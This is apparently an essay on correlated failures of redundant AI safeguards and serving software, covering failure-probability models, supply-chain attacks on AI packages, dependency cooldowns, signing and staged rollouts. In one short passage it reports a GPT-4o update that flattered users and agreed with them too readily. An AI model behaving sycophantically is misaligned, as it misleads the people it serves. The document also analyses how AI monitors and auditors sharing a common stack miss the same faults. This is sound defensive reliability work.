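Many software faults would affect only two of three filters, perhaps because the third runs an older version or never encounters the trigger. The alpha-factor model allows for such partial failures. Mosleh and Siu proposed it in 1987, and Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues described it in guidance for the NRC, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989). O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call it one of the most widely adopted common-cause models.

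The model starts from a count of failure events, sorted by how many components failed in each:

αₖ = (number of events in which exactly k components failed) ÷ (number of all failure events)

A hypothetical group of three filters has had 284 failure events. One filter failed in 270 of them, two failed in 12, and all three failed in 2, so the alpha factors are 0.951, 0.042 and 0.007. If the failures are spread evenly, each filter has failed 100 times: 90 times alone, 8 times with one other filter, and twice with both others.

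A tenth of each filter's failures are shared, so β is again 0.1. With Q = 0.01, the beta-factor model gives a probability of about 0.001 that all three filters fail. But only 2 of each filter's 100 failures involved all three, so the alpha-factor model gives a probability of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 for a shared failure of all three. Coincidences, such as a shared failure of two filters while the third fails by itself, raise the total to about 0.00021. In this example, the beta-factor model overestimates the risk by a factor of nearly five, and the third filter is quite useful.

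Testing safeguards only in pairs won't show which model of correlated failure is right. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives an example in which AI systems review another AI's work. Each system misses 10% of faults, and any two of them both miss the same 4.94%. If a shared cause always defeats every system, all three systems in a group of three miss the same 4.65% of faults, and all nine in a group of nine miss the same 4.64%. But if some faults are simply harder to spot than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures, the same pairwise result is consistent with 3.20% for three systems and 0.94% for nine.

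So the claim that a third safeguard barely helps is reasonable if all three receive their requests through a malicious gateway, but too strong if their failures overlap mainly because some requests are hard to judge.

### A thousand operators

For a regulator or an insurer, the question is how many companies will fail in the same year. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they are independent, about 10 fail in an average year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is

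√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

so nearly every year has between 1 and 20 failures.

Now suppose that all the risk comes from one event, such as a bad release of a shared package, which has a 5% chance of happening each year and makes 200 of the operators fail together. The average is still 0.05 × 200 = 10 a year, but the standard deviation is

200 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 44

In 19 years out of 20 nobody fails, and in the other year 200 operators do.

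A good safety record is therefore much weaker evidence of low risk when failures come from a shared event. If the risks were independent, a year without any failure would happen about once in 23,000 years. With the shared event, there is a 60% chance of ten such years in a row, and the risk in the eleventh year is the same as in the first.

The shared event can have this effect even if it causes only a minority of the failures. If the operators average nine independent failures a year, and a shared event has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing 200 more, it adds one failure a year on average. The standard deviation of the yearly total is then about 14.

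Insurers normally deal with uncertainty by covering more customers. With 10,000 independent operators, the average rises to 100 failures and the standard deviation only to 10, so the total becomes easier to predict. But if the shared event hits 2,000 of the 10,000, the standard deviation is 436, as large relative to the average as it was with fewer operators. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) describes this problem for cloud services, where one large outage could produce many claims at once and undermine the risk pooling that insurance depends on. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It lists a security flaw in the software that serves a model among the events that could affect every insured company using that model at the same time.

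The number of operators who share a fault also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that fast patching reduces the hidden risk, because developers rebuild much of the AI software stack every few months, so old flaws don't survive for long. This is fair for known flaws, but fast updating also spreads new ones, as SGLang's repairs did in 2026.

### What the incident record can supply

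The documented attacks provide some of the numbers for an explicit common-cause event, such as the exposure window. LiteLLM's malicious releases were on PyPI for 152 minutes in March 2026 and about 104 minutes in October. A company that installed the newest version once a day, at a random time, had an 11% chance (152 ÷ 1,440 minutes) of getting a malicious release in March, a 7% chance in October, and a 17% chance of getting at least one of the two. A company that kept installing the same older version had almost no chance of getting either from PyPI.

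An analyst who knows how operators install the package can calculate the exposed fraction. If half of 1,000 operators had installed the newest version daily and the other half had used pinned versions, about 53 would have received the malicious release in March. PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of downloads were unpinned gives only a rough idea of the real mix.

It is harder to estimate how often such events happen. Two attacks on LiteLLM in a year are statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one every four years to seven a year. This range is too high for most packages, since LiteLLM is in the record only because someone attacked it. A fair estimate would have to start from a list of packages drawn up in advance and count the ones that nobody attacked as well.

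None of these figures is a beta factor for AI safeguards. Estimating β requires records of how often safeguards on a shared stack fail and how many of those failures have a shared cause. The nuclear industry has such records, and O'Connor and Mosleh note that the NRC supports the alpha-factor model with a database of common-cause failures. No comparable records seem to exist for AI safeguards.

Testing could slowly fill part of the gap. If an operator examined 300 separate filter failures and found that none had a shared cause, it could be about 95% confident that β was below 0.01. The failures would have to come from many different days, because software faults tend to occur in long episodes. A fault that is active 0.1% of the time might occur as one episode of about nine hours a year. An operator who sent a million test requests through the filters on an ordinary day would find thousands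 of misses and probably no sign of that fault.

Values from other fields are a poor substitute. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508 gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design, a range that spans the 2% threshold in the example above. They also derive a figure of 0.46 from a panel of nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, whose votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. But that figure is an upper limit, it assumes that each judge misses 10% of faults, and the panel graded AI-generated text instead of blocking harmful requests. It also reflects everything that made the judges agree, including similar training data, not just their software. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that nobody can yet estimate how often each shared component causes joint failures.

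Until better data exist, an analyst can give a range. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, values of β from 0.01 to 0.3 give a probability of about 0.0002 to 0.003 that both fail. The top of this range is about 15 times the bottom, and the bottom is about twice the 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent.

### If attackers prefer popular packages

The example with 1,000 operators used a fixed 5% chance that the shared event occurs. That chance may instead rise with the package's market share, because popularity may attract attackers. If so, an analyst who estimated it from the history of less popular packages would underestimate the risk.

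How much this matters depends on what would happen if the market split up. Suppose all 1,000 operators use the same package, which has a 5% yearly chance of a malicious release, and every user of a compromised package suffers a failure. Then suppose the operators divide equally among ten packages.

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One package, 5% chance of attack | 50 | 218 |
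| Ten packages, 5% chance each | 50 | 69 |
| Ten packages, 0.5% chance each | 5 | 22 |

If each small package is as likely to be attacked as the big one was, there are ten times as many attacks, each with a tenth of the victims. The average number of victims stays the same, and only the very bad years become less severe. But if attackers carry out a fixed number of attacks and choose packages by market share, splitting the market also cuts the average by nine tenths. The objection therefore matters to anyone deciding whether diversity is worthwhile.

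One reply is that attackers often compromise whatever software they can get into, as the npm worm and the fake torchtriton show. LiteLLM had almost 500 times as many monthly downloads as Microsoft Agent Framework, yet attackers compromised both within a month in the autumn of 2026. In such cases the probability of an attack depends more on weak credentials and build systems than on popularity.

The access that software has also matters to attackers, so a gateway can be worth attacking even if few companies use it. Popularity may help with accidental bugs, because a larger group of users can find them sooner.

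These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. LiteLLM's attackers did end up with a very popular package, and the most useful of many stolen keys are those that give access to packages installed by thousands of build machines. The evidence is also biased, because people are more likely to notice and report an attack on a well-known package. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) proposes a software risk score that multiplies a piece of code's complexity and centrality by the number of packages that depend on it. The score uses popularity to measure how far a problem would spread, and leaves open whether popularity also makes an attack more likely.

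A sensible compromise is to put bugs and attacks in the tree as separate events and to try several assumptions about how the chance of an attack rises with market share. A company may reduce that chance by moving to a less popular package, but the benefit would shrink if many others moved to the same package.

### Shared software in published AI risk models

The quantitative AI risk models of 2025 and 2026 can represent shared software, but no general model seems to give it its own event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed methods. It involves estimating how often attackers attempt an attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows, then combining the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the probability of which others.

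If one cause influences several steps, the analyst can add it to the network as a "parent" of all of them. Murray and colleagues' example is the attacker's skill. A fault in a serving engine would fit in the same way, with arrows to each filter that runs on it. When two paths share a step, Murray and colleagues calculate it only once, which avoids treating C as two separate faults. However, their formula for alternative paths assumes that the paths are otherwise independent. For simplicity, they leave out the term that would normally cover causes missing from the model, including unlisted shared faults.

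The method's main application so far is to cyberattacks by people using AI, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The failure of an AI company's own filters is understandably not central to that problem, but shared software could matter on the victims' side, because a single flaw in a common program may expose thousands of targets to the same attack.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". It mainly discusses dependence between AI capabilities, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. According to the paper, modelers avoid the subject because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from 10 with 5 parameters to 45 with 10, and estimating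 all those correlations can add more uncertainty than it removes.

This is a good argument against modeling every possible correlation, but it is weak against including shared software, because an analyst can find out which safeguards run on the same engine without asking experts for probabilities. The beta-factor model then needs only one extra number for the whole group. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks for dependencies with a known cause and copulas, which are formulas for linking probabilities, for those without one. In a fault tree, an explicit event likewise generally suits a known cause, and a beta factor suits dependencies without one.

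Ghanem and Al-Bander's model comes closest to including shared software, though it covers only the auditing of AI systems. They list the components that an AI auditor may share with the system it checks: the model family, training data for alignment, tools, guardrails and hosting. Each shared component has some probability γ of making both miss the same fault. If the components fail independently, the probability that at least one does so is

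1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)(1 − γ₃)…

With three shared components at 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%, this comes to just under 1%. Adding more auditors on the same stack cannot bring the chance of a missed fault below that.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed most of the values behind their numerical results. In one scenario, a company's internal team uses a second AI agent from the same model family to check the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, counting only kinds of fault that the logs can reveal. Varying two of the assumptions gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

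## Limiting how many systems take a bad release

The expected damage from a bad release depends on how likely someone is to publish one, what share of users receive it (the exposed fraction), and how long it stays available (the exposure window). A package's developers can make a malicious release less likely, and the registry can remove one sooner. A company that only uses the package mostly controls its own exposure, because it decides when to install new versions.

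### Pinning with checksums

Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, so that new releases aren't installed automatically. Developers usually do this with a lock file, which lists every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies, and gives a checksum for each file. A checksum is a long number calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change produces a different one. The installer repeats the calculation on whatever it downloads and stops if the results differ.

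Pinning lowers the fraction of systems exposed to a malicious release, as it did in both LiteLLM attacks of 2026. It doesn't make such a release less likely or get it removed sooner.

A version number without a checksum gives less protection. In its guidance after the March attacks, PyPI warns that "pip freeze" doesn't produce a real lock file, because it records only names and versions. One version can include several files for different operating systems, so someone with a project's credentials could add a malicious file to a version that people already trusted. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, reports that PyPI now blocks new files from being added to older releases.

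Labels such as "latest" give even less protection, because whoever controls the project can move them to different code. The October attacker's image reached users of LiteLLM's "main-stable" label this way. Cornelißen recommends fetching Docker images by their digest, a checksum of the whole image. PyPI gives similar advice for GitHub actions. Following that advice would have protected projects from the tags that TeamPCP moved in Trivy.

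Python's installers are still improving their support for checksums. The *Announcement* of pip 26.1 by PyPA, which maintains pip, describes experimental support for pylock.toml, a standard lock-file format. According to Nesbitt's *This Week in Package Management* (2026), uv ignored requests for checksums in constraints files, a type of settings file, until version 0.13.0 in October. Before then, an operator who put the request there could have wrongly believed that uv was verifying checksums.

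A pin also protects a project only until someone changes it. Many projects use a bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, that proposes an update whenever a dependency has a new version. A company that accepts these proposals within hours is almost as exposed to a bad release as one without pins.

### Dependency cooldowns

A cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. With a three-day cooldown, a request for the newest LiteLLM installs the newest version that is at least three days old. If PyPI removes a malicious release within three days of its publication, no system with the cooldown installs it. If PyPI takes longer, those systems can install it only from the end of the third day until it is removed.

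A cooldown would have blocked most of the attacks described so far. The longest-lived malicious version of Ultralytics was on PyPI for 12 hours and 24 minutes, and the bad versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Microsoft Agent Framework were up for less than four hours, so a one-day cooldown would have blocked them all. The fake torchtriton stayed up for about five days over the holidays. A three-day cooldown would have let it through for the last two days, while a seven-day one would have blocked it. However, these are only the attacks that somebody noticed, and one that stayed hidden for a month would get past any of these cooldowns.

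In November 2025 Woodruff argued for cooldowns in an essay that reviewed ten prominent attacks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its conclusion that cooldowns won't stop every attacker but do hinder most. Package managers quickly added support. According to a list by Willison, uv has accepted a waiting period in days since version 0.9.17 in December 2025. pip 26.0, released in January 2026, accepted only a fixed date, which users had to keep recalculating. pip 26.1 added a period in days that April, and pip 26.2 extends the setting to lock files and the list of outdated packages, according to its *Announcement*.

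PyPI recommends setting the cooldown once for a whole machine and gives three days as an example. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

A cooldown needs a release date that an attacker can't change. Shocm (2026), in *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy*, explains that Composer, which installs PHP packages, got its cooldown late because the existing date could come from the publisher's own files. An attacker could therefore have made a new release look old. pip's cooldown setting uses the upload time.

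The installer must also apply the setting. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026), a roundup of new features, cites an old version of the JavaScript installer pnpm that ignored its cooldown during an attack. pnpm and npm now stop with an error if they don't recognize a setting. A company can avoid relying on every employee's settings by routing all downloads through one server that enforces the wait. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes such a server, which blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković examined were ordinary releases, as is normal for a cooldown, which delays many harmless updates to avoid a rare malicious one.

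### Security fixes that have to wait

Delaying updates also delays fixes. When developers publish a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI has made this much faster. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* describes a PHP flaw that attackers exploited in October 2026, within hours of the fix's release. A company with a seven-day cooldown on updates could have remained vulnerable for a week after the fix was released.

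The usual answer is to exempt security fixes from the cooldown. Dependabot and another update bot, Renovate, do this by default, and pip and uv users can set the waiting period to zero for a single installation. This answers most of the objection if someone has published an advisory identifying the release as a security fix. Without an advisory, the software can't distinguish an urgent fix from any other update. An exemption also restores some of the original risk, because a hurried fix can contain a new flaw, as SGLang's version 0.5.10 did.

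LiteLLM's users faced both dangers within a week. After the October attack, the developers told them to stay on version 1.106.2 or another older release. But *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* reports that paying customers were already getting a fix for a different vulnerability through a private registry, and that the developers planned to disclose that vulnerability on October 27. If the public fix came out that day, a seven-day cooldown without an exemption would have delayed its installation until November 3.

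LiteLLM (2026) has since made it standard to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through the private registry before releasing them publicly. This gives customers time to update before attackers can study the fix. Other users still have to install the fix quickly once it is public.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns depend on other people getting hacked first. People who install new releases immediately act as unpaid testers, and those who wait benefit when the testers discover the malware.

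The March attack on LiteLLM supports this. FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, after the malware froze an engineer's laptop. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that if the attackers had written better code, nobody would have noticed.

A rough estimate can assume that only people who install malware can discover it, and that each installation is equally likely to lead to a discovery. In March the first report came after 79 minutes. If 90% of installations had waited, the malware would have spread a tenth as fast and the first report would have taken about 13 hours, still well within a three-day cooldown. For the first report to take more than three days, about 98% of installations would have to wait, or about 82% if the malware were ten times as hard to notice.

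So cooldowns could become very common before they stopped protecting the people who use them. But under these assumptions, Paterson is right that the harm falls on people who don't wait. The same number of machines would be infected before the first report, and all of them would belong to those people.

The main reply is that people can find malware without being victims. Security researchers scan new releases on PyPI and report suspicious ones through a special channel. *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* says that the vast majority of malware on PyPI disappears within hours. Most of that malware is in new packages with few users, so this may be less reassuring for popular ones. Still, researchers at the security company Upwind were the first to report the malicious LiteLLM release in October. In the Telnyx attack, reports from researchers whom PyPI trusts triggered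 an automatic quarantine.

Scanning shortens the exposure window for everyone, including people who don't use a cooldown. Faster quarantine after the first report would shorten it further. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. At the attack's average rate of about 780 downloads a minute, acting immediately would have prevented roughly 56,000 of the 119,000 downloads, or somewhat fewer if the pace had already slowed. Telnyx's automatic quarantine took even longer, 1 hour and 57 minutes, presumably because PyPI's system needed several reports before acting.

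Scanners look for malicious code, however, and seldom find accidental bugs. If every company waited exactly seven days, a faulty GPU kernel could go unnoticed for a week and then reach all of them on the same day. Companies can help prevent this by choosing different waiting periods, or by having some of them try new versions early on isolated machines that hold no keys.

### What a signature proves

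Trusted Publishing is meant to make a malicious release less likely. Traditionally, a project uploads to PyPI with a token, which works like a password and stays valid until someone revokes it. With Trusted Publishing, the developers tell PyPI which repository and which automated job may publish the package. When the job runs, GitHub or a similar service gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and issues a token that soon expires, so the project has no long-lived token for an attacker to steal.

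The same process can create an attestation, a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package. The record includes the file's checksum, so nobody can attach it to a different file. Three attacks show how useful such records are.

| Malicious release | How it reached PyPI | Signed build record |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The project's own build, with a poisoned cache | Genuine |
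| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Direct upload with an old token | Missing |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (March) | Direct upload with a stolen token | Missing |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 (October) | The project's own build, with redirected source code | Genuine |

In the Ultralytics attack, build records helped investigators, though they did not stop the first two malicious releases. The records showed PyPI that these releases had come from the project's normal build, so the malicious code was either in the repository or added during the build. The later two releases had no record and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. An installer that required the usual record would have rejected them. PyPI expected such attacks to become less effective once installers began checking for these records.

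That check would not have worked for LiteLLM in March. The project adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so a missing record would not have looked unusual. Adopting it earlier would have helped if the developers had also revoked the old token, which Ultralytics had failed to do.

By October, LiteLLM had Trusted Publishing, signed Docker images and a separate repository for releases. The attacker used stolen accounts to redirect the release job from BerriAI/litellm to Berri-AI/litellm and get past an approval rule that the developers had relaxed that week. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so an installer that checked the signature would have accepted it.

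A valid signature proves only that a particular build process produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. The process may still have used code that the developers didn't review or run on a compromised machine, and an impostor may have approved the release. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored key to sign its images, which leaves one fewer key to steal. This would not have prevented the October attack, because the attack didn't require stealing the signing key.

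Comparing a package with its public source code can reveal tampering that a signature can't. SafeDep's *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* compared them file by file and found an extra line in the build settings that added a folder of malware to the package. Neither the line nor the folder had ever been in the public repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the code on GitHub also stayed clean throughout the March incident.

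The comparison is hard to automate because LiteLLM's genuine releases also differ from the public code. Four other files in the October release differed only by a harmless line that the genuine releases contain too. A strict check would have flagged clean versions as well, and people would probably have learned to ignore it.

### Staged rollout and canary servers

Signatures don't help with accidental bugs, since the developers really did write the faulty code. Operators instead limit the damage with a staged rollout. They install the new version on a few servers, called canaries, and compare these with the rest. If the canaries do well, the operators move on to perhaps 10% of servers, then half, then all. This way, fewer servers are exposed while the bug is still unknown. The comparison can also shorten the time the bug is active.

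A canary has to handle enough requests to reveal a problem. Suppose 0.5% of requests normally fail, and a bug raises this to 0.6%. In 10,000 requests, the bug adds 10 failures to the usual 50, but chance alone changes that number by about 7. In 100,000 requests, the bug adds 100 failures to the usual 500, and chance changes that number by only about 22. An operator who checks the canary too early will probably approve the faulty version.

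A company with two content filters can apply the same idea by updating one filter a week before the other. If nine in ten serious bugs show up within that week, and the company then cancels the second update, staggering prevents about nine tenths of the joint failures that new releases would have caused. Staggering takes almost no extra effort, and it also works against malicious releases unless the two filters share a machine or keys.

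Some faults appear only under full load. OpenAI once moved ChatGPT to a new Redis cluster with the wrong connection limit. The company had tried the cluster in staging (a test copy of the service) and on canaries, and had written live data to the old and new clusters at once, but none of this created enough connections to reach the limit. The service failed when all the traffic moved over, and OpenAI restored it by returning to the old cluster. A later audit found that the connection limit was the only relevant difference between the two clusters, so comparing their settings beforehand would have been a better test than the canary.

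A staged rollout can also miss faults in code that doesn't run during the rollout. Willison quotes Google's report on a June 2025 outage of its cloud services. Google had released, one region at a time, new code for checking customers' quotas, and nothing went wrong because no policy used the code yet. Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the new code crashed in every region.

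A LiteLLM bug in September 2026 had an even rarer trigger. In version 1.100.0, the gateway's record of failed attempts roughly doubled with every retry, so ten retries made it about a thousand times as large. This caused trouble only if the model provider kept failing while Redis was also unreachable. Both happened to one customer, and a single process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory. A canary with a working Redis would have looked healthy, so the operator would have had to cause both failures deliberately to find the bug.

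### Settings files and the CrowdStrike update

Google had released its code in stages, but not the policy that triggered the bug. Companies often send out settings and data files faster than programs, partly because they use these files to respond to new threats. Cloudflare's outage in July 2019 began with a new firewall rule. Such rules skipped most of the company's usual release stages so that they could block newly discovered attacks quickly. Staging these changes can delay protection, just as cooldowns can delay security fixes.

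The best-known case is the CrowdStrike update of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike's security program regularly receives small files that describe new threats. One of these files made the program look for a 21st value when it had only 20. Earlier tests had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never tried to read it. CrowdStrike sent the file to customers without releasing it in stages and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate.

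LiteLLM's malicious March releases were available for about twice as long as CrowdStrike's file but had only 119,000 downloads. Much of the difference is because CrowdStrike sent its file directly to running machines, whereas a PyPI package reaches a machine only when a person or program installs it. Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay a version behind, which is a kind of cooldown, but that setting applied only to the program, not to the threat files.

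AI software can have the same gap. A LiteLLM gateway loads a list of models and prices that the developers can change without a new release, so pinning the package doesn't pin the list. In January 2026 the developers published a list with a formatting error, and the gateways fell back on an older copy that came with the package. The only harm was that some users lost cost tracking for newer models for about 20 minutes. If the gateway had crashed on a bad list, every installation that loaded the list could have stopped at once.

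### Quality tests and rollback

Watching canaries for errors won't catch a release that makes answers worse while the service stays up. Operators need to send test questions to the live servers continuously and grade the answers, as Anthropic began to do after the three Claude bugs of 2025. This shortens the exposure window, but only for problems that the tests measure.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, shows the risk of relying on such tests. It made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

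Rolling back to an earlier version is often the fastest remedy because nobody has to understand the bug first. It works only if the operator has kept the old version and that version can still use any data the new one has changed.

Rollback is riskier after an attack than after a bug. People who had installed LiteLLM's October release could not safely replace it with pip, because the malware ran whenever Python started and pip is a Python program. They had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling, or rebuild the environment. Either way, they then had to replace every key the machine could access.

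## Whether running different software makes failures independent

If a company updates its two filters a week apart, both still end up on the same software, and a bug that has been in that software for months can disable both. The company could instead run the second filter on a different serving engine, numerical library or make of chip.

Running different software helps with some faults. While the vLLM bug spoiled Gemma 3's answers, the same model ran correctly on Hugging Face's library, so a company that used both would have had one working filter. Supporters of software diversity have often hoped for more. They argued that if two teams write two programs separately, the programs should fail independently, and multiplying their failure rates would then give the correct probability that both fail.

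Engineers tested this idea long before modern AI, under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system accepts the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. Airbus later used two separately written programs to control the flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long.

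### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs for the same task. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

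The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those 1,255 inputs.

The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. The figures below are averages over every possible pair or group of three programs.

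| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, where the system fails only if both do | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three programs that vote, where the system fails if at least two do | 37 | 1.1 |

A second program therefore prevented about 98% of failures, yet pairs failed about 36 times as often as multiplication predicts.

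Pairs of programs differed greatly in how often they failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Program 24, also from California, failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any Virginia program. The programmers who wrote 20 and 24 had worked equally separately, so only testing could have shown which program was the better backup.

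About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers.

### The critics and the reply

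Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's method was casual, because the programmers were students working alone on a small class project and did too little testing. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that an experiment at UCLA had given different results, with almost no identical faults among its six programs.

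Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. A NASA experiment also addressed the objection about method. It produced 20 programs using a process much like UCLA's, one of the critics worked on it, and its results were also inconsistent with independence.

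The objection about size is harder to dismiss, because these programs had a few hundred lines each and a serving engine is far larger. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that diversity was useless.

Other researchers sometimes cited the experiment as if it had shown that. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. In one experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures, a useful gain but much less than the 98% above. However, the designs differed, because this system also had to detect the first version's failure before it could switch to the second.

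### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

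P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another.

Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard, and each filter has a 0.1 chance of missing a hard one. Neither filter ever misses the rest. Each filter then misses 1% of requests overall, and independence predicts that both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The correct figure is

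0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

which is ten times higher. Of 10,000 requests, the first filter misses 100, all of them hard. Because they are hard, the second filter misses 10 of those 100, instead of 1.

A variance can't be negative, so in this model separately developed programs never fail together less often than independent ones would. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. That can't be true of content filters, since a disguised request is harder to recognize than an open one. It probably isn't true of serving engines either. Requests that end abnormally may be hard for programmers to handle, since both redis-py and SGLang failed to clean up after them.

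A third filter of the same kind would still reduce the miss rate in this example from 0.001 to 0.0001. This requires that any one filter can block a request, because majority voting can increase failures. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs will fail on it about 65% of the time.

### When different methods can do better

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

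P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, diverse programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the filter example, the sign depends on whether the requests that are hard for the first filter also tend to be hard for the second.

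| Hard requests for the second filter | Both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| The same 10% as for the first | 1,000 |
| A random 10% | 100 |
| A completely different 10% | 0 |

Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and found a negative one in another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

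Two different filters can miss more requests than two of the same kind if the second filter is worse overall. If the second has different weaknesses but misses 15% of the requests that are hard for the first, the pair misses 1,500 requests per million, compared with 1,000 for two filters of the first kind.

A company therefore has to test the pair it plans to use. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 times. That is feasible for many filters. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need.

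### Three kinds of chip at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Because it uses different chips, two of the three bugs it had in the summer of 2025 affected only TPUs. The third bug was in the routing, so it was not limited to TPUs.

The variety of platforms also caused problems. Each platform needs its own optimizations, and the compiler bug that caused the lost tokens arose only because one of the platforms used that compiler. According to InfoQ, Anthropic has to check every infrastructure change on all the platforms and configurations. The differences between platforms made the bugs harder to diagnose. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the flexibility justified slower development and a worse experience for customers.

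Each request to Claude runs on only one of these platforms, so using several limits how many customers a fault affects. It does not give any one customer a second chance at a correct answer, as two filters on different chips would if both checked every request.

### What two different engines still share

Changing the serving engine changes only one layer of the stack.

| What differs for the second filter | Faults this can avoid | What the filters may still share |
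|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | Errors in the first engine's own code | Numerical library, copied code, package registry, build tools |
| Make of chip | Errors in one chip's compiler or kernels | Engine, and kernel source that runs on both chips |
| Model provider | The first provider's routing and server errors | Gateway and its stored keys |
| Model | Weaknesses in the first model's weights | Training library, engine, gateway |

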